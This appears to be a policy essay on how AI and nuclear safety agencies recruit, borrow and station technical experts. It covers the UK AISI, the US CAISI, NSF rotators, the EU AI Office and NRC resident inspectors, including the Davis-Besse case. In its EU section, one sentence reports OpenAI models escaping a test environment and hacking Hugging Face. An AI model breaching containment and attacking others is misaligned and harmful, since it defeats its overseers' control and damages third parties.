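AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and can sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status in the UK or something similar. Those rules exclude most Americans, and so would exclude much of the Californian labs' workforce.

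The exemption does not cover every job that needs a scientist. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement *Workstream Lead* sought people to run research teams for £125,000 to £135,000. The institute described this as a technical leadership role and filled it through open competition. The department could not sponsor visas for the role and did not list Americans among the eligible nationalities.

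The post also required Security Clearance, for which applicants usually need at least two years' recent residence in the UK. So a researcher arriving from San Francisco could join one of these teams but would have had little chance of leading one by this route. Developed Vetting, a higher level of clearance, usually requires ten years' residence.

Many of AISI's jobs require neither, and the agency would lose many candidates if they did. But AISI studies cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons with the national security agencies. A newcomer without clearance can test whether a model gives dangerous help, but may be unable to see the intelligence on who might use it. AISI probably needs some people who understand the models and others who can read the intelligence, because foreign researchers are unlikely to be able to do both for several years after they arrive.

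### What the recruits made possible

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

By then AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times. Its red team passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the faults and report back. Davies told the newspaper that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". He is describing his own team's work, and AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily check how much stronger the systems become.

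The findings are some evidence of the testers' skill, though. If a weak team examines a model and finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may have missed a fault. A team that keeps finding faults, which the developers then try to repair, has shown contributory expertise.

It is harder to say how much of this came from AISI's recruitment, because AISI also had the companies' consent and far more money than CAISI. Money and access would have been little use without people who could run the tests, but a government that copied only AISI's hiring methods should not expect the same results.

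Irving also describes his advisory work, which does not appear in test reports. When he started, he spent about 80% of his advising time on a narrow technical subject, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and 20% on broader advice. By the end, he spent about 20% on a narrow subject, by then alignment, and 80% on broader advice. AISI gained a chief scientist who could explain the technology to officials across government. An agency that uses its practitioners this way should expect them to do less hands-on technical work.

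### Tours of duty

Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", meaning a limited period of public service in the middle of a career spent elsewhere. This makes the pay easier to accept, since a researcher might give up a much higher salary for two years but not for twenty. The 24-month appointments formally set a similar limit.

Staff can stay longer if the Commission agrees. In 2024–25 it considered 49 requests from across government to extend appointments at the higher pay level, approved 41 as submitted and refused two. A department can also make a temporary employee permanent, using a selection process that the Commission has approved as fair and based on merit. So AISI can probably keep most staff who want to stay, although each case takes some work.

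Short stays mean constant recruitment. If each post stays empty for a while between one person and the next, the share of posts empty at any time is

gap ÷ (length of stay + gap).

Suppose an agency has 100 technical posts, people stay for two years, and replacing each one takes three months. The agency then has about 11 empty posts at any time and has to make 44 hires a year. If people stayed for four years, it would have six empty posts and make 24 hires a year. If they stayed for two years but the agency filled each post in a week, it would have only one empty post. These figures are illustrative, not AISI's, but they suggest that an agency relying on tours of duty always needs to hire quickly, not just while it is setting up.

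AISI lost several of its biggest recruiting successes in 2026. Irving left after about two years, saying he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to keep advising AISI.

He also started a non-profit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, reported its launch in June. The non-profit brought together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small organisation that works on the theory of how neural networks learn. It launched as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would become Resolution, because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent.

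The founding team included two other members of AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more of their colleagues were expected to join later. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders chose independence over joining a frontier lab, partly because they wanted to be free to say loudly that alignment is very difficult, if that is what they find. They also acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that recruiting them might worsen the shortage for others.

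Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks after the first conversation, its philanthropic funder had committed $108 million, with another $52 million available if the founders hired well and needed the computing power. The full amount is nearly twice AISI's annual funding. Resolution promises pay well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it will not match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. AISI has to compete for researchers with organisations like this as well as with the labs.

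Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The careers page lists another senior scientist, Yarin Gal, as a former research director. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* names as the charity's first chief executive someone who had helped set AISI's priorities.

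These departures are not enough to estimate a turnover rate, because they are only the ones people announced, and most of AISI's engineers could come and go without anyone outside noticing. In the example above, 44 of 100 people leave every year even when everything works as planned, so half a dozen departures would be few. A better measure would be the share of staff who leave before their two years are up, and the share who stay on when AISI asks them to.

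It matters more that several people left the same team. The alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that funds outside research, and AISI needs someone who can tell promising proposals from poor ones. An agency can usually cover for six departures spread across six teams, but if all six come from one small team, it may have nobody left who can interview their replacements.

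The founders' destinations are more reassuring, because none of them left AISI for a company whose models it tests. AISI lost their expertise, but it doesn't have to wonder whether a job offer influenced their findings. Keeping Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair also preserves some of what they knew. A small drawback is that an adviser who runs an alignment non-profit would have to stay out of any decision about grants in that field.

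### CAISI's directors

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 45 people at AISI's top rate of pay, including pensions, with nothing left for computing. The centre also had trouble keeping a director in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of why.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gives the department's version. Burns was still going through the joining process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The site corrected the article, which had originally stated that Burns would leave CAISI.

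The Washington Post reported that Burns was already director when officials asked him to resign. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, summarises the Post as reporting that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The accounts conflict on whether Burns had taken up the job, but not necessarily on the reason, because the department gave none. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. It is odd that anyone in the White House was surprised by Burns's most recent job, but one office may have chosen him without consulting another.

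Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. But when the department announced his appointment in April, its spokesman simply called him the next director and praised the scientific leadership he would bring.

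Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had been sworn in on 30 June as head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, which leaves Raman running both the centre and the much larger institute.

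An acting head with another full-time job can keep tests going, but is poorly placed to recruit. Researchers considering a large pay cut want to know who they will work for and whether the organisation will still have the same purpose in a year. AISI's director is also interim, but until 2026 its scientific leaders had been there long enough to build teams.

### When experience disqualifies

Burns had worked at two frontier labs, which is about the best preparation anyone could have for testing their models. If the Post is right, he also lost the job because of that experience.

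Regulators have reason to worry about hiring a company's former employees, who may go easy on old colleagues or be harsh towards the company's competitors, and may own shares in the company. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an agency that refused to hire anyone who had worked for them would exclude most people with first-hand knowledge of how such models are made. The agency could not easily gain that knowledge by studying the models from outside, since the companies do not tell even AISI's researchers how they train them.

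Most technical staff can manage a conflict of interest with a former employer by not testing its models. If an agency tests models from four labs, a tester who used to work at one of them can still work on the other three. Directors cannot step aside as easily, because they decide which models to test first and what to publish, and a decision about one company affects its competitors. They therefore face the strongest objections to their past employment, although they may also have the most use for what they learned there.

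Britain has been more willing to accept people with ties to AI companies. Leung came from OpenAI and went on to advise both AISI and the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Burns had worked for Anthropic and could not give up that tie as Hogarth gave up his shares.

Independence may not have been the main concern in his case. If officials had feared that lab employees would be too lenient, his time at OpenAI should have worried them too, but the Post's account mentions only Anthropic, the company in dispute with the administration. A new hire can reduce a conflict of interest by selling shares or stepping aside from particular tests, but a political objection to a former employer is harder to deal with, partly because nobody can predict which company will be out of favour next.

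An agency can avoid some of this by recruiting people who have never worked for a lab. Davies came to AISI from university and Beaumont from an intelligence agency, and attacking a model takes different skills from building one. Fall and Raman had experience running scientific institutions, which helps a director but does not replace having worked on the technology. CAISI could manage with such a director if it had enough practitioners under them. However, those practitioners would mostly come from the same few companies, and after April 2026 they have reason to wonder whether their CVs might be held against them.

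## Borrowing experts through secondments and panels

Unlike Burns, who had left Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI, secondees usually remain employees of their home organisation, which keeps paying them and holds a job open. The agency may reimburse some or all of the salary. Secondees work in the agency's offices and take instructions from its managers. When the loan ends, they return to their home organisation with whatever they have learned about how the agency works.

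Borrowing an expert can be quicker than hiring one, and the expert arrives with up-to-date knowledge. But the expert's home employer still decides their next promotion, and that employer may be an organisation the agency oversees.

### Who pays

Suppose a biosafety agency borrows a ventilation engineer from a university that has a BSL-3 laboratory. If the university pays her salary, the agency gets an engineer for free but has a reason to stay on good terms with the university, which could refuse to renew the loan. The engineer would also be paid by an organisation that her colleagues inspect. If the agency reimburses her salary instead, it owes the university no favours, and her conflict of interest is smaller but doesn't disappear, because she still plans to return to the university.

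Payment also affects whom an agency can borrow. Large organisations can more easily afford to lend an engineer for a year without charge than small ones can. An agency that relied on staff lent for free would probably borrow mostly from the largest organisations it oversees, and their approach to safety might come to seem like the norm.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The main US law on such loans is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). It lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits, and state and local governments without the usual federal hiring process, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. Tribal governments can also lend staff.

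A loan can last up to two years, and the agency's head can extend it by two more if that benefits both organisations. The two organisations negotiate how to split the cost, and the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research team, notes that the agency may pay all, some or none of it. After four continuous years, the borrowed employee must return to their regular employer for at least 12 months before another loan. Loans separated by less than 60 days count as continuous, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on government purchasing. Loans can also be part-time or intermittent.

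For-profit companies can't lend staff under the Act. It covers governments, universities and certain "other organizations", such as federally funded research centres and non-profits that provide research or advice to governments. CAISI could borrow a computer scientist from a university or a tester from a suitable non-profit, but an engineer employed by a frontier lab would have to resign and join by another route. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also excludes many of the people who know most about the newest models.

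A company could still get around the restriction by funding a non-profit that then lends the researcher. The loan agreement would name the non-profit as the employer, so the agency would have to ask who funds the non-profit to learn of the company's role. Since 1997 each agency has certified for itself which "other organizations" qualify, according to the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). An agency that badly wants a particular expert may not check the non-profit's funding closely.

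### Rotators at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at US universities, has used the Act for decades to borrow scientists, whom it calls "rotators". NSF awards grants and does not regulate hazards, but many rotators help decide which researchers in their own field get money, so their conflicts of interest resemble those of a borrowed inspector. Auditors have examined the arrangement repeatedly.

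Rotators cost NSF more than its other staff. They made up about 12% of its workforce on average from 2008 to 2017 but 17% of its staff costs, according to EPTA's *National Science Foundation*, a summary of a GAO report. The average rotator therefore cost about 1.5 times as much as the average for other staff (17 ÷ 12, divided by 83 ÷ 88). Part of the difference must reflect seniority, since the other staff include administrative staff. The federal salary cap also does not apply to rotators, and NSF reimburses their universities for most of what they earn.

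According to GAO, NSF began in 2017 to require new rotators' home institutions to pay 10% of their salary and benefits. This saves public money, but it also means universities applying for NSF grants pay part of the salaries of people who help award them. The share is small and would give a university little influence, but an agency overseeing dangerous research would have more reason to refuse it.

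The National Science Foundation's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) suggests that rotators make the agency's workforce more diverse and strengthen its connections with institutions around the country, but neither benefit shows that they choose better research. The agency also lets rotators travel to their home institutions and attend conferences so that they can continue their own research. This keeps their knowledge current, and it keeps them close to colleagues whose proposals they may handle.

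Auditors have long worried about that closeness. GAO's *National Science Foundation Conflict of Interest Problems With Grants* (1981) identified "a significant number of problem cases" involving short-term staff, most of whom had received NSF grants or could receive them. In 2017 NSF's inspector general urged the agency to make sure that staff could not open proposals in which they had a conflict of interest, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) was still telling Congress about ways to improve the controls. Weak controls do not prove that anyone made a biased award, but a rule against handling a friend's proposal is hard to rely on if the computer system lets the rotator read it.

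NSF also put rotators in charge of permanent staff. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that in October 2024 rotators held 18 of the 36 division director posts and six of the eight assistant director posts above those. In all, 27 rotators directly supervised 197 of NSF's 2,002 employees and indirectly supervised another 827.

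Federal guidance has prohibited borrowed employees from supervising staff since at least July 2022. They may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, discipline or reward staff. On 30 September 2024, OPM confirmed to NSF that it could not use its borrowed employees, known as rotators, as supervisors. Over the next three months, NSF advertised two more supervisory jobs as open to rotators and left two earlier advertisements up.

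NSF agreed with the inspector general's findings but said it had only a fixed number of senior executive posts to which it could transfer the rotators' duties. An agency that fills senior jobs with borrowed staff for long enough may end up with no permanent posts for their replacements.

### The EU AI Office

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the European Commission's AI Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It relies on temporary staff and outside advisers.

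Many of the AI Office's new recruits will be contract agents. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026) advertises about 40 such posts for 2027, subject to the budget. They include technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six years. Only EU citizens can apply.

The Commission can also borrow seconded national experts, mostly from member states' administrations. Their home employers continue to pay their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance. These secondments normally last no more than four years, and the experts may not hold management posts. Their conflicts of interest are more likely to be national than commercial. For example, an official on loan from a country with a leading AI company would be an awkward choice to investigate that company or its rivals. The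 staffing figures reported for the AI Office in 2026 do not count these experts separately.

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The European Commission appointed all 60 in June 2026. Eleven are from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so the panel gives the AI Office access to people it could not employ.

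The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the alert lets the Commission demand information from the developer and test the model. A member leading a task can also ask the Commission to demand information if a third of the panel agrees, though the AI Office can refuse. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, even though alerts are probably the panel's strongest power.

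### How independent is the panel?

During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that might appear to compromise their independence, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. The form in its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies and research funding over the previous five years.

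Past employment does not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both on the panel, used to work at OpenAI. A professor whose university takes money from an AI company could probably also serve, provided she declared the funding.

An earlier draft required panel members to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that conflicts on the panel are impossible to manage because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues instead that many of the best researchers have some tie to industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members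 have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

The argument that the panel is impartial as a group is strongest for alerts, because 31 members have to vote for one. It is weaker for ordinary tasks, which the Commission may give to one lead member and two contributors. If one of those three has a conflict of interest, the impartiality of the other 57 members does little to offset it. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns the work.

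The panel's independence from the AI Office also matters. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is both a member of the panel and the office's lead scientific adviser. He can tell each what the other needs, but he may find it awkward to vote for an alert that implies the office has missed something.

### Did staffing keep pace in 2026?

The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates advanced models, had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It had about 40 in late September, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The safety and compliance units had 71 people combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

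McNeil (2026) gave a more encouraging figure in the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reporting on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The September figure suggests that few of them had joined the safety unit by then. The 38 may even be hires for the 40 or so posts advertised for 2027.

If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two numbers may not cover exactly the same work, but the office would have to keep growing after 2027 to get close to 160.

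Slow recruitment is part of the reason. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, describes a hiring process that took several months, during which some candidates took other jobs. At least two of the office's employees had left for AISI that year. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced Abate's appointment around the start of August 2026.

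The office has used its new powers despite the shortage. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, and the panel contributed some of the questions.

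Regulators need more people to check companies' answers than to ask the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes how several campaign groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify what AI companies report. The AI Act scientific panel can't do much of this work. If each of its 60 members gave two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, about the work of six or seven full-time employees. The panel was still working out the scope of its first projects when it met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

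More staff would not have clarified how far the AI Act covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Secondees, advisers and permanent staff

The table compares the three arrangements. The entries are judgements, based partly on the cases above.

| | Secondee | Part-time adviser or panel member | Permanent hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if the employer agrees | Slow to appoint (the EU panel took almost a year), then quick to consult | Often months |
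| Currency of knowledge | High on arrival, then declines | Stays high if the adviser still does research | Declines without regular contact with the field |
| Loyalty | Divided between the agency and the home employer | Mainly to another job or to the field | Mainly to the agency, unless the employee hopes to join a company |
| Confidentiality | The secondee takes sensitive knowledge back to the employer | Manageable if the agency limits access to each task | Easiest to protect until the employee leaves |
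| Institutional memory | Lost when the loan ends, unless someone else learns the work | Limited, because advisers see only part of it | Best, if people stay |

Confidentiality is especially difficult with secondees, because someone who has spent a year reading several laboratories' submissions will still remember them after returning to one of those laboratories. The EU panel reduces the risk by showing information obtained from a developer only to the members working on the relevant task, who must first explain how they will protect it. An agency could restrict a secondee's access in the same way, though this is harder with someone who works in the office every day.

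Borrowed experts are best suited to tasks with a clear endpoint, such as designing a new test or advising on a rare pathogen. Permanent staff are better placed to run investigations, which may last for years and require someone to explain the agency's decisions in court.

### Signs that borrowing has gone wrong

One warning sign is that temporary staff run permanent functions, as at NSF. The AI Office could develop a similar problem. Its new posts are legally titled "Contract Staff for auxiliary tasks", but the job is to enforce the AI Act. Six years may be long enough for most cases, but an employee whose one-year contract is not extended could leave during a case. The agency can look for cases in which the only person who understands the evidence is due to leave before the case is likely to end.

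A secondee may also handle a case involving their home employer. A regulator could catch the obvious examples by comparing the files secondees have opened with the employers they have declared. That check would miss a secondee reviewing the home employer's main competitor, or a company that funds the home employer's research, so a manager also has to know who those competitors and funders are.

If an agency keeps renewing a secondment, the secondee's practical knowledge may be no fresher than a permanent employee's by the fourth year. The agency also still shares the secondee's loyalty with another employer.

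## Stationing inspectors on site

A resident inspector works full-time at the site under inspection but, unlike a secondee, is always on the regulator's payroll. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each US nuclear power plant and a few at fuel factories and construction sites. They get to know one site far better than a visiting inspector could, but they spend most of their working time among the people they inspect.

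### A week at the plant

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators. They walk through the plant, observe tests and repairs of important equipment, and read the plant's fault reports to check that staff are fixing the faults they find. Plant employees can bring safety concerns to them. The inspectors sometimes inspect at night or at weekends, and they regularly update their supervisor in the regional office on the plant.

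The NRC's baseline inspection program sets some of a resident inspector's work, and every plant receives these inspections, however well it performs. Residents used to check fire protection in 16 to 24 areas of a plant each year, for example. NRC's *ROP Resource Analysis*, a review of inspection staffing in 2002, estimated that a resident had 1,283 hours a year available for inspections, compared with 996 for an inspector who worked from a regional office.

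Some residents served in the US Navy's nuclear program or worked in the industry, and others come straight from university. They train in the NRC's rules and in reactor technology, then go before a board of at least three examiners, who ask how they would handle situations they are likely to face at a plant. A new graduate takes about two years to qualify fully.

No resident inspector is expert in everything that can go wrong at a nuclear plant, so specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect areas such as welding, radiation protection and security. If a resident notices that workers keep repairing the same pipe, a welding specialist can judge whether the repairs are sound.

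Residents do not always get that help. The NRC's inspector general surveyed them for a 2014 audit, and only 52% felt that they received timely, high-quality technical support. Nearly a fifth did not think the agency properly considered people's backgrounds when it assigned them to plants. An agency that overlooks a practitioner's background can waste much of what that person knows. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, recalled a student he taught at the NRC's training centre who had spent 30 years working on pressurised-water reactors, but whom the agency had put on the course for boiling-water reactors.

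Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must also tell their managers about any existing relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. Keeping this distance must be awkward in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

### Why the NRC put inspectors on site

Before 1978, all NRC inspectors worked from regional offices. They spent only about 25% of their time at plants, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983). They spent the rest preparing, travelling and writing up their inspections, and even at the plant they often read records instead of watching the work.

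From June 1974 to October 1976, the NRC and its predecessor agency tried basing inspectors at two locations close to groups of reactors. The inspectors spent more time on site and learned more about the plants, and there was no clear evidence that they lost their objectivity.

In 1977 the NRC compared five arrangements:

- inspectors based in regional offices, as before
- an inspector living near a group of sites, as in the trial
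- at least one full-time inspector at each site
- an inspector on site 24 hours a day
- the same, with an inspector also watching the control room 24 hours a day

According to Greher, Thompson and Slider's *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (1980), the third option was chosen because it would more than double inspectors' time on site but cost only 30% more than the existing program. Each hour on site would therefore cost at least a third less. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost much more without making the inspectors correspondingly more useful.

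The NRC also recognised that the winning option carried the greatest risk to inspectors' objectivity, because it would usually put a single inspector in daily contact with the company. The trial could not show how serious that risk was, because its inspectors had covered several reactors from nearby rather than working full-time at one. The agency hoped to limit the risk by choosing mature inspectors, keeping them in touch with regional supervisors and restricting how long they stayed.

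The first 20 resident inspectors moved to their plants in summer 1978. The following March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC faced calls to inspect every site much more. In July 1979 the commissioners decided to station at least two residents at most sites, and Congress funded 146 more posts. A second inspector would add inspection hours, and the agency thought this was also the best protection against one inspector growing too close to the company.

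Most of the early residents were experienced regional inspectors, and many of their colleagues did not want to follow them. In the year to November 1980, the NRC lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had been told they would move to a plant or had reason to expect it. The program was meant to give the NRC more knowledge of its plants, but in its first years it also drove out some of the agency's most knowledgeable staff. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training.

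The companies liked having resident inspectors, who could explain the rules and pass technical problems on to the right person at the NRC. But they were unwilling to tell Greher and colleagues' interviewers that residents made the plants safer, perhaps because they were reluctant to suggest that their plants had needed to be safer.

### How long should an inspector stay?

The NRC has made four changes to its limit on tour length, the time an inspector stays at one site. Callan, then the agency's most senior manager, set out most of this history for the commissioners in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997).

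| From | Limit | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and turnover high; objectivity had not been a problem; many sites were getting a second resident |
| 1984 | None | GAO had warned that compulsory moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and a supply of experienced people for other NRC offices |
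| 1998 | 7 years, phased in | To save money on moves, and to test a longer stay |

The five-year limit of 1981 had little effect at first, because the NRC feared that many residents would resign if it enforced the rule. It estimated that a resident would lose an average of $7,700 on each move, even after the government paid its share. The change to seven years began as a budget measure expected to save $1.75 million. In 2024 the limit was still seven years, and the NRC also had a minimum of four.

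GAO objected to compulsory moves mainly because they wasted inspectors' knowledge of their plants. Nuclear plants in the United States had no standard design, and the companies ran them differently. Resident inspectors generally told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems.

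If an inspector stays for the full tour, the share of it spent at full proficiency is

(tour length − time to learn the plant) ÷ tour length.

| Tour length | If learning takes two years | If learning takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 60% | 80% |
| 7 years | 71% | 86% |

Going from three years to five adds 13 to 27 percentage points, but going from five to seven adds only 6 to 11. So the first extension added much more expertise than the second. The formula is crude because it gives no value to an inspector's early work and ignores any later loss of independence.

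A second resident inspector also helps keep experience at the plant when inspectors rotate. If two inspectors serve five-year tours and arrive two and a half years apart, one of them will always have been there for at least two and a half years. With evenly spaced three-year tours, that minimum falls to a year and a half. Staggering arrivals costs almost nothing, but it works only if inspectors complete their tours.

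GAO thought the NRC could protect residents' objectivity without compulsory moves. Some regional offices were already changing a resident's supervisor every three years, sending supervisors to the plant monthly instead of quarterly, or lending residents to another plant for about two weeks. One resident said that seeing other plants helps inspectors judge whether a plant is clean enough. Canada had kept two residents at each of its plants for about 20 years without making them move. Its regulator told GAO that it had not identified any possible cases of lost objectivity, but a regulator that never moves its inspectors may have trouble noticing such cases.

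### Turnover and the five-year limit

The arithmetic above assumes that inspectors stay until the limit. Callan's figures suggest that in the 1990s many did not.

In November 1997, residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years, down from 1.79 and 2.33 years in 1994. These averages measure time served so far, not the length of completed tours. If everyone had served five years and arrivals had been evenly spread, the average would have been 2.5 years.

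As a rough estimate, the average completed tour probably lasted 1.4 to 2.7 years for residents and 2.1 to 4.3 years for seniors. The low figures are the average time inspectors had served so far, which would equal the average completed tour if inspectors were equally likely to leave at any point. The high figures assume that all tours were the same length, so the average inspector was halfway through. Tours could have been longer than this if many inspectors had recently arrived, because that would have pulled the averages down.

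That wave is likely, because losses were rising. The resident program lost 19 people (11.0% of the total) in fiscal year 1994 and 39 (22.3%) in fiscal year 1997. If every inspector had the same chance of leaving each year, only 28% would still be in the program after five years at the 1997 rate, compared with 56% at the 1994 rate. Some of those who remained would have changed plants.

For ordinary resident inspectors, turnover probably limited expertise more than the five-year cap did. Many seem to have left at about the time they had learned the plant. Some were promoted to senior posts elsewhere, which helped another plant but left their own with a newcomer. Whether turnover also mattered more than the cap for senior resident inspectors is less clear, because their tours may have come close to five years.

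The cap and the turnover are difficult to separate, though, because an inspector who knows that a costly move is coming may look for another job early, as GAO had predicted. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 22 took other jobs at the NRC, and some of them may have reached the limit. The other 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. Callan did not report how many had been close to a compulsory move, which would have done much to show how far the cap contributed to the turnover.

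The NRC struggled to replace its on-site inspectors. Recent advertisements had attracted almost no applicants from inside the agency. The NRC often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying on the job.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid, and the acid had eaten through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure, was still holding back the water.

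Resident inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant the whole time its reactor vessel head was degrading. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the damage had been preventable and described what the inspectors had known.

The signs were easy to notice. Boric acid clogged the coolers that chilled the air around the reactor, and staff had to clean them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. Staff normally changed the filters on the plant's radiation monitors once a month, but by late 1998 they were changing them weekly, and at times daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, or rust, and suggested that it had probably come from a very small steam leak.

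The residents knew about the leak, the coolers and the filters, which were discussed in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. They also told their branch chief at the regional office, who noted the symptoms repeatedly in a logbook over about three years. But the leak was below the legal limit, and the company always had a plausible explanation. It blamed flanges on the lid, for instance, and many of its staff continued to blame them after a 1999 inspection found no leaking flanges.

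The best chance to catch the problem came in spring 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel. The senior resident learned of boric acid on the lid but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals, in a quantity that had not seemed significant, but was not sure which of the plant's reports he had read. One of them described red-brown deposits, estimated the amount at 15 gallons (57 litres) and included photographs.

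He trusted the plant because, the year before, he had carried out a special inspection after boric acid corroded a valve there, and had come away with a favourable view of the company's plans to prevent a repeat. An inspector new to Davis-Besse would not have had that reassurance, but might also not have known about the valve or the filters that had been clogging since late 1998.

Visiting specialists did not catch the problem either. One watched tests of a weld on the lid the same week the plant filmed the deposits, and did not recall seeing any boric acid there. In 2001 a team examined how the plant dealt with its own fault reports. The team chose which reports to read from a list of one-line summaries, where the red-brown deposits were summarized only as "boric acid leakage from the weep holes".

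Only a few people elsewhere in the NRC knew of tests showing that a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure could corrode steel at about four inches a year. Most people in the industry and at the NRC expected the acid to dry into harmless crystals on the hot lid.

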